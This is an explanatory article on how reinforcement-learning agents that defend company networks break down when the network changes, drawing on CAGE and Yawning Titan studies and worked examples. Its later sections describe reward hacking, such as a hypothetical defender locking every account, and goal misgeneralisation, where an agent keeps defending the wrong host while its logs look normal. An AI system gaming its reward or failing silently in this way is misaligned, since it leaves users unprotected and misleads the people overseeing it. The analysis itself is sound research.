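# Distribution shift and non-stationarity in reinforcement-learning agents that defend enterprise networks

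## Security agents trained by reinforcement learning, and how company networks change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring more numerical reward. Researchers have trained such agents to defend computer networks. During an attack, the agent reads security alerts and chooses, step by step, whether to inspect a machine, rebuild it, cut a connection or do nothing. These agents learn almost entirely in simulated networks. Companies add and remove machines, install patches, rewrite alert rules and face new attackers, so the situations an agent meets in use can differ from those in its training, a difference called distribution shift. An environment that keeps changing while the agent works in it is called non-stationary.

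The wider field is called autonomous cyber defence. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London defined it as systems that harden a network, detect threats, respond and recover "without direct human tasking". After interviewing government and outside experts, they listed requirements for a trustworthy system, including adaptability to new threats and the ability to work in environments that do not exactly match the training environment. Companies already automate some responses with playbooks, which are scripts that isolate or reimage a machine when a known signature appears. But Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

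### What a defending agent observes, does and earns

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition from 2022 that became a standard test for a single defender, gives the agent a list of 52 bits at each time step. The list has four bits for each of 13 hosts (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*). They encode the attacker's latest activity on the host (none, a scan or an exploit) and how far the attacker has compromised it (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024, *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*). The bits don't include the host's name or role, so only its position in the list distinguishes the factory's operational server from an office computer.

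The agent takes one action per step. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) lists every action available in CAGE 2. Monitor sweeps the whole network for alerts, and Analyse examines one host in depth. Eight decoy actions set up fake services that slow an attacker down. Remove evicts an attacker who has a foothold on a host but lacks root access (full administrative control). If the attacker has root access, Remove fails and the agent must use Restore, which returns the host to a clean state. The agent has 145 choices when each pairing of an action with a possible target is counted separately. Other simulators also let the agent isolate a single host or block traffic between two parts of the network.

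After each step comes a reward, usually a penalty. In CAGE 2 it is

$$R = -0.1(h-1) - s - r - 10i$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of hosts and servers on which the attacker has root, $r$ is 1 if the defender has just used Restore, and $i$ is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. (The $-1$ inside the bracket allows for the attacker's starting foothold, which the defender cannot remove.) Suppose the attacker holds root on three hosts, the starting one included, and on one server, and the defender restores a machine. The reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2, and a successful disruption in the same step would take it to −12.2. A perfect episode scores zero.

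The weights reflect judgements about what matters. A Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of attacker control over one office machine, so if nothing else is at stake, rebuilding that machine is worthwhile only when it prevents more than ten such steps. An organisation with a different view of downtime would choose different weights, which would lead to a different policy. Rewards of this kind, which assign values to many states and actions, are called dense. Bates and colleagues compared them with sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations, and trained 25 agents for each setting. They judged the agents by the largest number of compromised machines at any moment within a step, because the ordinary reward does not count a machine that is compromised and recovers before the step ends. In the simpler of their two simulators, the reward that performed best on average gave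 +1 for a step with no compromised machine and −1 for a step with every machine compromised. The −1 alone performed worst.

### The mathematical model and the learning algorithm

Researchers write this arrangement as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) define an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$ of the network's possible states, the available actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and a discount factor. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the future depends only on the present state and action, not on how the network got there.

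A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much distant rewards count. A penalty of −10 that is 50 steps away counts as about −6 when $\gamma = 0.99$ but only about −0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent trained with the lower value would have almost no reason to prevent it.

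A defender never has the full state of a network, so a partially observable MDP (POMDP) is the better model. It adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(o \mid s,a)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$ after action $a$. Different states can produce the same observation. A host with no alerts may be clean, or it may be compromised by an attacker who has not triggered one. Hicks and colleagues also stress that the environment includes everything outside the defending agent, including the users and the attacker. $P$ therefore depends on the attacker's habits as well as the behaviour of the machines. A policy that is optimal for one combination of $P$, $O$ and $R$ may no longer be optimal if any of them changes.

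*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is among the most widely used ways to train these agents. PPO runs the current policy through a batch of simulated steps and estimates an advantage $\hat{A}$ for each action, roughly how much better the outcome was than a learned forecast for that state. It then adjusts the neural network to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Large changes can ruin a policy, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new probability and its old one and maximises the average of $\min(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A})$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase this average further. After several passes over the batch, PPO discards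 it and collects a new one with the updated policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39. PPO has no information about networks outside the batch, so if restoring a server after an exploit alert repeatedly prevents the −10 penalty in the simulator, it will make that response more common.

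Agents that learn this way need a simulator. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it rebuilds healthy servers and ignores intruders, and it learns from the resulting penalties. On a live network, these mistakes would interrupt people's work or let intruders steal data. Training also takes many attempts. Bates and colleagues trained each of their CAGE 2 agents for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps. Oesch and colleagues say training generally takes thousands to millions of episodes, each ending in a reset to a known starting state, and point out that nobody could reconfigure a real network that often. A simulator avoids both problems, though a policy may also learn features of the simulator that real networks don't share.

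### Three simulated networks

Yawning Titan is the most abstract of the common simulators. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, describe a program from the UK government that represents a network as a graph, with machines as nodes and possible connections as edges. It leaves out operating systems, protocols and passwords on purpose, so that researchers can set up new layouts quickly. Each node has a vulnerability score, a flag for isolation, and two records of compromise, the true one and the one the defender can see. The defender can scan, lower a node's vulnerability, evict the attacker, reset a node, place a decoy, or isolate and reconnect a node. An attack by an intruder of skill $k$ on a node of vulnerability $v$ succeeds with a probability of

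$$\frac{k^2}{k + (1 - v)}$$

An attacker with skill 0.5 thus takes over a node with vulnerability 0.9 about 42 percent of the time. If a patch lowers the vulnerability to 0.5, the attacker succeeds 25 percent of the time.

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, models hosts in more detail, including their operating systems and user accounts. It underlies the CAGE challenges, run since 2021 by TTCP, a defence research programme of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAGE Challenge 2 uses one fixed layout of 13 hosts in three subnets (separate network segments). The first subnet contains five user machines, the middle one contains three enterprise machines and the defender's own host, and the operational one contains three hosts and the server that keeps a factory running. The attacker starts each episode with root access to one user machine. It then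 has to discover other hosts, find their services, exploit one and gain root, moving from host to host until it can disrupt the operational server.

Two scripts attack the network. B-line starts with knowledge of the layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without that knowledge and tries to gain root on every host in a subnet before entering the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves the network alone when it isn't under attack. The organisers ran each defender against each script for 1,000 episodes at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Over 100 steps, the first entry in their results table averaged about −14 against B-line and −17 against Meander, where a single disruption subtracts 10 points. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a later addition,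 RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps.

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, which opened in February 2024, is much larger. Five agents defend a military base's networks, with restricted communication between the agents. The simulator generates new subnets in each episode, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user hosts in each security zone and 1 to 5 services on each machine. Every zone gets 16 host slots so that observations stay the same length, and unused slots stay at zero for the whole episode. In the published layout, four of the agents receive 92 values per step, and the one defending the three headquarters zones receives 210. Analyse takes two steps, Remove three and Restore five, and an agent cannot cancel an action once it has begun. Agents can also block or allow traffic between zones.

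The challenge also has simulated users on every host, and most of the penalties depend on them. The defenders lose points when a user cannot work or reach a service, whether because of the attacker, a Restore in progress or a connection that a defender has blocked. Each user action has a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alert, and users occasionally let an attacker in by opening a phishing email. An episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three mission phases with different penalties. For example, the penalty for a failure of local work in one operational zone is 1 point in the opening phase and 10 points when that zone's mission is active. Rice and colleagues found that the code also deducts a point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. This penalty made up 41.4 percent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers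 use as a reference.

Despite this variety, CAGE 4 keeps the same zones, timetable of phases and rules about which zones may connect in every episode, and its official evaluation uses a single scripted attacker. A defender that scores well has handled different numbers of hosts but has not been tested on a reorganised company.

### What changes in a company network

Company networks change in ways that none of these simulators fully covers. Oesch and colleagues note that devices join and leave, attackers adopt new goals and techniques, and a business may give more weight to confidentiality one year and to availability the next. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) add upgrades, mechanical failures, and the effects of attack and defence, since isolating a subnet changes the network's structure. Staff also install and patch software, work different hours,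 and adjust the rules that decide which events raise an alert.

Rules for US federal agencies give some idea of how quickly networks change. *Binding Operational Directive 23-01*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, required civilian agencies from April 2023 to run automated discovery of the machines on their networks every 7 days, and to begin checking each discovered machine for vulnerabilities every 14 days. The directive excludes containers, which are packaged programs that often run only briefly, and software hosted by outside companies. The intervals reflect a regulator's view of how stale an inventory may become, rather than a measurement of how many machines come and go in a week. That number presumably differs a good deal between a hospital and a software firm.

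Patching follows its own timetable. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reported a June 2026 directive that sets patching deadlines according to risk and leaves very little time for the most urgent repairs. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a deadline two days away for flaws in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. If an agency met that deadline, a simulator that modelled its servers correctly on Monday would have been wrong by Friday about which exploits worked. The deadline does not measure how much networks changed, but it shows that patching can change many machines at once.

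Each change alters a different part of the POMDP, and the difference affects what an agent could notice.

| Change | Example | Part of the POMDP it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts join, leave or move | A department adds two servers | States $S$, actions $A$ and observations $\Omega$ gain or lose entries; transitions $P$ follow the new connections |
| Hosts get new addresses or a new order | A subnet receives a new address range | Observation function $O$, and which machine each numbered action reaches |
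| Software and patches | An exploit stops working | Transitions $P$ |
| User activity | Staff work late at the end of a quarter | Observation function $O$, through false alerts; transitions $P$, through phishing |
| Logging and alert rules | An analyst silences a noisy rule | Observation function $O$; also $\Omega$ if a new type of alert appears |
| Attackers | An intruder scans more quietly | Transitions $P$, and often $O$ |
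| Business priorities | A service becomes critical | Rewards $R$ |

Simulator settings show that changes can matter even when the network layout stays the same. In CAGE 4, an aggressive scan of a host takes one step and has a 75 percent chance of raising an alert, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and has a 25 percent chance. An attacker who switches between them changes both the pace of the attack and the evidence it leaves. With a 1 percent chance of a false alert per user action, doubling user activity doubles the expected number of false alerts, even on a healthy network. By default, the CAGE 2 defender observes every attacker action, but Oesch and colleagues considered lower detection rates realistic: 50 percent for the creation of a new user account, 15 percent for a new process and 5 percent for a new session.

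Ramamurthy and Dhir treat the network's connections as fully determining both the transition and the observation functions. This simplification works for a study of layouts but is too narrow for a network in use. The patch in the Yawning Titan example cut the attacker's chance of success from 42 to 25 percent without changing any connections, and an analyst who silences an alert rule changes the observations but not how the machines behave. A change in business priorities is even harder for an agent to notice, because the alerts and the machines' responses stay the same and only how serious a wrong decision is changes. Agents normally stop learning once training ends, and may then receive no reward signal that would reveal the new priorities.

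### One-off shift and continuing change

Suppose an engineer trains a policy on a simulated network with transition, observation and reward functions $P_0$, $O_0$ and $R_0$, then installs it on a real network with $P_1$, $O_1$ and $R_1$. If the real network doesn't change after that, the shift happens only once. The gap between the two networks may be large, but it is fixed, so data from the real network will stay valid. The engineer could close the gap by retraining once, or by training on a range of simulated networks wide enough to include one similar to the real network.

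Under continuing non-stationarity, the functions change while the agent is running, so they are written with a time index as $P_t$, $O_t$ and $R_t$. This drift can be gradual, as when a company replaces its laptops over a year, or sudden, as with an emergency patch. Ramamurthy and Dhir define the graph version as a sequence $G_t = (V_t, E_t)$ in which nodes and edges can appear, disappear or change their attributes over time. Data from such a network becomes less useful as it ages, and a retrained policy starts to go out of date as soon as it is installed. Most real deployments would face both an abrupt change when the agent leaves the simulator and continuing drift for as long as it runs.

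Not every change makes an environment non-stationary. When a defender isolates a host, the network's connections change according to $P$, so a policy can learn the consequences through ordinary training. Ramamurthy and Dhir count the effects of agents' actions as non-stationarity, which blurs this distinction. CAGE 4's random layouts don't make an environment non-stationary either. Each episode has a different network, but all the networks come from one fixed distribution, so a defender can train and be tested on the same distribution.

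The mission phases in CAGE 4 come closer to real change because the penalties shift in the middle of an episode. But the first value in each defender's observation gives the current phase. With the phase included in the state, the rewards are a fixed function of the state, and the policy can learn a separate response for each phase. When a company moves its payroll to a new server, the defender receives no such value and has to infer the change from its usual alerts.

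## How training ties a policy to temporary details of a network

A policy that scores well may have learned to protect a company's most important server, or only to protect whichever machine held a certain position in its input during training. As long as nothing changes, both policies take the same actions and earn the same return. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ after a change.

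### A server that moves

Suppose a simulator lists a network's hosts in numbered slots, and slot 3 holds the payroll server. An attacker compromises the server at every fifth step from step 5 to step 100. The defender loses 10 points for each step that ends with the server compromised and 1 point for each restore. It acts after the attacker in each step and keeps count of the steps.

One policy restores slot 3, which holds the payroll server, every five steps. It removes each compromise immediately, so it loses only one point for each of its 20 restores. A second policy restores whichever host is the payroll server every five steps, and it also loses 20 points. Then the company moves payroll to the machine in slot 8, and the attacker follows. The second policy still loses 20 points. The first loses 20 points restoring slot 3 and another 960 because the server stays compromised from step 5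 through step 100, which is 96 steps at 10 points each. Its total loss of 980 points is 20 more than that of a defender that does nothing.

| Policy | Points lost in training | Server moves to slot 8 | Server stays, but attacks come every 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore slot 3 every 5 steps | 20 | 980 | 320 |
| Restore the server every 5 steps | 20 | 20 | 320 |
| Restore the server whenever it is compromised | 20 | 20 | 14 |
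| Do nothing | 960 | 960 | 940 |

The last column shows a different change, in which the attacker strikes less often. Both timetables still do much worse, because intrusions now fall between the scheduled restores and last up to four steps. A policy can therefore still work after one kind of change but fail after another.

Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when several policies earn the same return in training but behave differently elsewhere. The first three policies in the table take identical actions in training, so no training outcome leads PPO to favour the one that will still work after a change. Which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as its neural network's random starting weights and how easily the neural network can represent each rule. Training longer on the same enterprise network doesn't help, because 20 points is already the smallest possible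 loss. PPO can separate the policies only if training includes situations where their rules lead to different results.

Published experiments contain similar ties. In one set of Yawning Titan simulator tests, Bates and colleagues arranged the machines in a line and had the attacker always enter at the same one. When the attacker moved first in each step, the agents trained on the two best rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps of an episode and achieved the best possible result. The paper reports how many times the agents restored a machine, but not which machines they restored. They could have achieved this result by always restoring the entry machine or by restoring whichever machine was compromised, but only the second policy would work if the attacker entered elsewhere.

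In their CAGE 2 experiments, two quite different defences also received almost the same standard score. Agents trained on the standard reward lost 0.99 points per step, and agents trained on a much simpler reward lost 1.01 when scored by the standard one. The first group used 57 of its 86 restores per episode on enterprise machines, while the second used 63 of its 75 on user machines.

Sometimes the training program removes variety that the simulator offers, such as CAGE 4's random layouts. Rice and colleagues found that the trainer for the reference defender KEEP started all 25 parallel environments from the same random seed and kept replaying the same scenario. They retrained one version of KEEP on a single layout and another on fresh layouts. The single-layout version led at every checkpoint except the last, where it was 70.4 points behind. It may have learned details of its one layout,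 but they ran the comparison on only one training seed. In their other tests, three runs of the same recipe with different seeds ended up to 126.7 points apart, so chance could account for the gap.

### Slots and sensors

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss how to build better simulators for training defenders. Hicks and colleagues, who ran the workshop, published its findings in April 2026. The findings are expert judgement rather than experimental results, but several of the problems the participants identified also appear in other researchers' measurements.

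One concern is that most simulators pack observations of the whole network into a single fixed-length list, and an ordinary neural network has separate weights for every position in that list. In CAGE 2, the third host occupies bits 9 to 12 and the eighth occupies bits 29 to 32, so what the neural network learns about an exploit alert on the third host does not automatically carry over to the same alert on the eighth. The output also has a separate entry for restoring each host. The policy can therefore easily learn the rule "restore slot 3", but it cannot learn "restore the server" because the observation omits hosts' roles.

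According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024), all the earlier CAGE 2 defenders its authors knew of used this format. The format also fixes the size of the network, so a policy built for 13 hosts has no input for a fourteenth. The number of machines determines the natural length of both the observation and the list of actions (Symes Thompson and Mavroudis, 2024, *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

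In CAGE 2, a policy also has to learn which decoys suit a machine by its slot number, because the observation contains nothing about software. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists the decoys that each host can run. One enterprise machine can run four kinds, while the next in the list can run only one. If an administrator installed different services, what the policy had learned would be out of date, even if every machine kept its slot.

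When Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the order of the 13 hosts, the performance of a leading CAGE 2 policy collapsed. They concluded that the policy had learned nothing meaningful about the network. This conclusion is a little too strong, because shuffling would also ruin a policy that had learned sound tactics but tied them to each host's position in the order. With the original order, the CAGE 2 policy had scored better than the graph-based agent they proposed instead. A host's position is informative as long as the layout stays the same, so training makes use of it.

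The workshop's participants also objected to what they called "magic" observations, which a simulator copies from its own internal record and no real sensor could supply. An example is a bit that indicates whether a host is compromised. Real defenders have only imperfect alerts. A policy trained on magic observations relies on such a bit always being correct, which is true only in the simulator.

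The third policy in the constructed example has this weakness. It restores the server whenever the server is compromised, and it loses 20 points with perfect information. If a sensor had only a 50 percent chance of detecting the compromise in each step, the average loss would rise to about 208 points, even with the same network and attacker.

Participants were just as critical of observations that contain too little information. A few bits per host can leave out evidence that a human analyst would have, such as which program triggered an alert. They recommended building observations from the output of real monitoring tools. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) takes this approach in CAGE 4, with agents that choose which host to act on using only information that a real intrusion-detection system would provide. This removes one misleading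 pattern from training, but the policy can still come to depend on the alert rules in force at the time.

### Regularities that exist only in the simulator

Simulators contain programming errors, and a learning agent adapts to them as if they were real properties of the network. Emerson and colleagues found that CAGE 2 mislabelled one type of decoy as another, that some exploits failed on hosts where they should have worked, and that only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. They also found that intrusions on some hosts often failed to appear in the defender's observations. They think these errors probably influenced the strategies agents learned, but they did not measure the effect.

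Two other errors affected the competition itself. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that the winning defender achieved its best scores on a version in which an exploit failed on two of the user machines and the first observation falsely showed scans of every host. The organisers corrected both errors in August 2022, after the deadline, and the paper retrains the winner before using it as a baseline. For a policy trained on the old version, the correction amounted to a change in the network, because an exploit that had never worked on those two machines began to work.

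A simulator can also mislead an agent while working as designed. CAGE 4 silently discards any command an agent issues while an earlier action is still running, but the team still loses the usual point for a discarded Restore. The official observation does not show whether an agent is busy, so KEEP's code looks this up separately and holds back new commands while it is. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off in the finished policy, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode, almost all of them penalties for restores that never took place.

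They also trained KEEP from scratch with and without the check, using four pairs of random seeds. In every pair, the version trained without it was ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 updates on, by 63 to 460 points when both were tested with the check. The way one bookkeeping rule was handled therefore affected what the agent learned as well as how it was scored. A management system in a real company might queue a second command or reject it with an error, and a policy adapted to silent discarding would have no experience of either.

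Timing is another such regularity. In most simulators, the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, but on a real network either can act at any time. In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested how much the order matters by reversing the turns after training. They used MiniCAGE, a faster rewrite of CAGE 2 by Emerson and colleagues.

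| Order of turns in training | Tested with defender first | Tested with attacker first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 |
| Random | −19.9 | −28.4 |

The hosts, the exploits and the attacker's script stayed the same, yet agents trained to move first lost more than four times as many points when they had to move second. Agents trained to move second lost only about five more points when they had to move first. Training with a random order removed most of the large loss, but these agents did worse under either order than agents trained on that order alone, as is common when training covers more than one situation.

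A policy can also learn the patterns of a scripted attacker. Because B-line always takes the shortest route, a defender can learn where it will appear next without learning how to recognise an intrusion. The workshop's participants considered fixed attackers reasonable in early development, when they make errors easier to find, but expected policies trained only against them to transfer poorly. McFadden and colleagues judged that 23 of the 66 papers did nothing about the changing conditions of their security task and another 13 dealt with them only in part. The most common omission was to assume that the other actors, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour.

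Because every CAGE 2 episode starts afresh, the agent never takes over a network that an intruder has occupied for months, and its own mistakes affect it for at most 100 steps. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders gain access months or years before they attack, and that a fixed ending prevents an agent from learning about any consequence that comes later. A fixed ending, which a company's network doesn't have, also favours short-term gains. In CAGE 2, restoring an office machine takes more than ten steps to produce a net gain if only the effect on that machine is counted, so restoring it for that reason is never worthwhile near the end of an episode.

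Resets can affect which reward appears to work best. Bates and colleagues got their best results by rewarding the agent for keeping every machine clean, and they attribute this partly to each episode starting in or near that state. An agent that started with several compromised machines would have to clean them all before it received its first reward.

### Rewards that stand in for security

A simulator cannot measure security directly, so its designers base the reward on quantities they can count, such as compromised machines and restores. Goodhart's law, which economists first applied to policy targets, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because it searches for whatever behaviour raises the reward. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent earns a high return through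 behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward. McFadden and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a defender that locks every account, which keeps attackers out but also prevents legitimate users from logging in.

The CAGE 2 agents trained by Bates and colleagues are a less extreme case. With the standard reward, the attacker disrupted the operational server only 0.03 times per episode but gained privileged access to enterprise machines 21.8 times. Other agents received only one reward, +1 for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the user machines. Against these agents, the attacker disrupted the server 0.28 times per episode and gained privileged access 1.3 times. The researchers suggest that the standard reward may favour giving up the enterprise machines and keeping the attacker stuck there, which they consider unacceptable in practice.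 A factory owner who cared only about production might disagree, since the standard agents protected the operational server better. Whether the behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on what the organisation wanted, which the reward formula doesn't record.

The standard reward also contains assumptions about the current network and attacker. It subtracts 0.1 points per step for a compromised host in the operational subnet, the same as for an office machine, even though an attacker there has fewer steps left to reach the operational server. Bates and colleagues argue that the formula would work poorly against an attacker who used this route. A policy that maximizes its reward can therefore still be out of date, because the reward was fitted to temporary conditions.

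The workshop recommended that evaluators look beyond average return, which measures how well an agent has optimised the reward it was given and so can't reveal an error in that reward. They can instead record what happens on the network, including which hosts the attacker reaches, how it reaches them, and where the defender concentrates its actions.

### How the failure affects a working network

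Most of the outdated policy's 980-point penalty in the constructed example comes from the payroll server, which stays compromised for 96 of the 100 steps while the agent works on another machine. The agent also restores slot 3 twenty times. If that slot now holds an accountant's computer, the accountant loses unsaved work every five steps. The one-point penalty for each restore was set when the restores served a purpose, so the 980 points may understate the damage.

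The failure can also go unnoticed. The policy may have learned to give "restore slot 3" a probability of 99 percent at every fifth step. That probability reflects how well the action worked in training, not how closely the present network resembles the training one. After the move, the policy keeps the same schedule and the same probability, and its log shows 20 restores, all completed on time. Nobody computes the reward on the live network, so the loss of 980 points is not recorded. To find the failure, an administrator would have to check whether slot 3 still holds the server.

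McFadden and colleagues warn that such "silent failures" can occur when software or firewalls change, but they did not measure how often this happens or how long the failures last. No defender of this type is known to be in production, so there are no incident records.

### Lost skill and the wrong goal

A policy can fail in two ways after its environment changes. It may lose its skill and respond to unfamiliar observations with scattered actions, such as restoring healthy machines at random or doing nothing during an attack. Or it may keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The agent's behaviour in training fits both the intended goal and another one, and in a new situation it pursues the other. "Goal" here means a consistent pattern of behaviour and does not imply intentions. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022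 with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

The equivalent in network defence would be a more capable policy than the simple timetable above. It might investigate every alert on slot 3, place decoys along the routes to it and remove intruders within a step. After payroll moves to another slot, the policy would keep defending slot 3 just as well, even though nobody needs the machine there. An observer would probably notice scattered actions sooner than this orderly defence of the wrong host. The cause also differs from reward hacking, because the reward may have been entirely correct in penalising the loss of the payroll server, which was in slot 3 during training.

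No published experiment appears to have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in a network defender. The agents that gave up enterprise machines in CAGE 2 did so on the network they were trained on, which suggests a poorly chosen reward instead. Ramamurthy and Dhir changed the order of the hosts, and McFadden and colleagues changed the order of the turns, but both studies reported total rewards. A low total does not distinguish an agent that acts haphazardly from one that skilfully defends the wrong machine.

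A suitable test would swap the roles of two hosts, leave everything else unchanged and record which host the agent protects. The observations would have to include each host's role. With CAGE 2's 52-bit observations, an agent that kept defending slot 3 might have been unable to detect that the server had moved.

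## When hosts are added, moved or renumbered

Giving every host on a company network a new address does not change its connections, software or importance, but it can disrupt a policy that identifies hosts by their position in a list as much as a move to an unknown network would. Since 2022, researchers have tested trained defenders on networks with hosts reordered, reconnected, added and removed. The two main remedies they have tried are policies that ignore how hosts are numbered and training on many different networks.

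### Policies trained on one layout

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) took the six PPO defenders their team at Apple had entered in CAGE Challenge 2 and ran them, without retraining, on three altered networks. The first alteration swapped four user machines, along with their operating systems and the paths by which an attacker would discover further hosts. The second swapped two enterprise servers and their operating systems. The third left the machines unchanged but added paths, so that each of the four user machines led to two enterprise servers instead of one.

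A defender's total is the sum of its average scores in six games, against B-line and Meander at 30, 50 and 100 steps.

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Paths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 37 models | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One model trained in stages | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One tuned model | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
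| Separate policies for action and target | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(For the 37-model vote after the first swap, the paper prints a total of −166.2, but the six averages beside it add up to −140.9.)

The two entries that combined several models' votes had the best scores on the original network, but their scores worsened by the largest proportion in both swaps. After the swap of user machines, most of the loss came in games against B-line, and less came against Meander, which reaches the servers only after taking every user machine. The server swap worsened scores against both attackers. Wolk and colleagues think this is because the decoys a policy had learned for one server failed on the other's operating system. The swaps therefore combine renumbering with a change of software, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

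Wolk and colleagues considered such swaps less likely in practice than unknown paths, because a company usually knows some facts about each of its machines. Their reasoning depends on someone updating the simulator's list of hosts as the network changes.

A simple rule-based defender restores machines according to the latest alerts, whatever the network's layout. Its score stayed within a few percent of the original on all three networks, but that original score was about −824, far below the worst result in the table.

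In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested renumbering by itself. They trained three defenders on the standard CAGE 2 network, each using a graph neural network, which reads hosts and their connections as a graph. One defender then joined its results for all the hosts into a single list in a fixed order. It had the best total of the three on the original network, −57.30. When they changed every host's number, its total fell to −1,950.72, about the same as the −1,999.41 of a defender that picks actions at random. The other two defenders don't depend on the order of the hosts, and their totals changed by less than 2 percent.

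All these totals use the same scale. The −57.30 is the sum of the scores from the same six games that Wolk and colleagues used. King and colleagues give the random score without its minus sign or a breakdown, but it matches, to the second decimal, the sum of the six random-play averages that Wolk and colleagues list. A defender that does nothing scores −3,112, so even the renumbered policy was better than no defence.

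Ramamurthy and Dhir found a collapse of similar size after shuffling the hosts. Their PPO agent followed the design that won CAGE 2. Its average score over 100 steps fell from −13 to −699 against B-line and from −16 to −521 against Meander. The standard deviations after the shuffle were 426 and 312 points, so scores varied greatly between episodes.

### How a graph policy works

King and colleagues represent the CAGE 2 network as a graph whose nodes are hosts, subnets, open connections and files. Each node starts with a list of numbers that encode its properties, such as a host's operating system and whether it is a server. The policy chooses an action in three stages.

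The first stage is message passing, in which each node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. King and colleagues use a standard layer called a graph convolution:

$$H^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} H^{(\ell)} W^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\right)$$

$H^{(\ell)}$ has one row of numbers per node. The matrix $A$ records which nodes are connected and counts each node as its own neighbour. The matrix $D$ holds the number of connections per node and turns the sum over neighbours into a kind of average. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The size of $W$ depends on how many numbers describe a node, so the same weights can be applied to 13 hosts or 100.

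Suppose a server is connected to two office machines, A and B, and only A has an alert, so A starts at 1 and the others at 0. If each machine averages its own value with its neighbours', the first round gives the server 0.33, A 0.5 and B 0. In the second round, B averages its 0 with the server's 0.33 and gets 0.17, so its value now reflects an alert two connections away. Renumbering the machines changes the order of the rows but not the values.

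In the second stage, one small neural network takes each host's row as input and scores every action the defender could take on that host. With ten kinds of action and 13 hosts, it produces 130 scores, which the policy converts into probabilities. A fourteenth host adds ten scores but no weights. To score actions on a connection, such as blocking traffic between two subnets, the policy combines the rows of the two endpoints.

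King and colleagues' simpler order-independent model stops there. After two rounds of message passing, however, a host's row contains nothing about machines more than two connections away, so the policy cannot weigh an alert here against a worse one in a distant subnet. Their other model adds a third stage, pooling, which keeps a summary $g$ of the whole network:

$$g' = g + \phi_g\left(\mathrm{POOL}_i\{\phi_v(g,z_i)\cdot\phi_a(g,z_i)\}\right)$$

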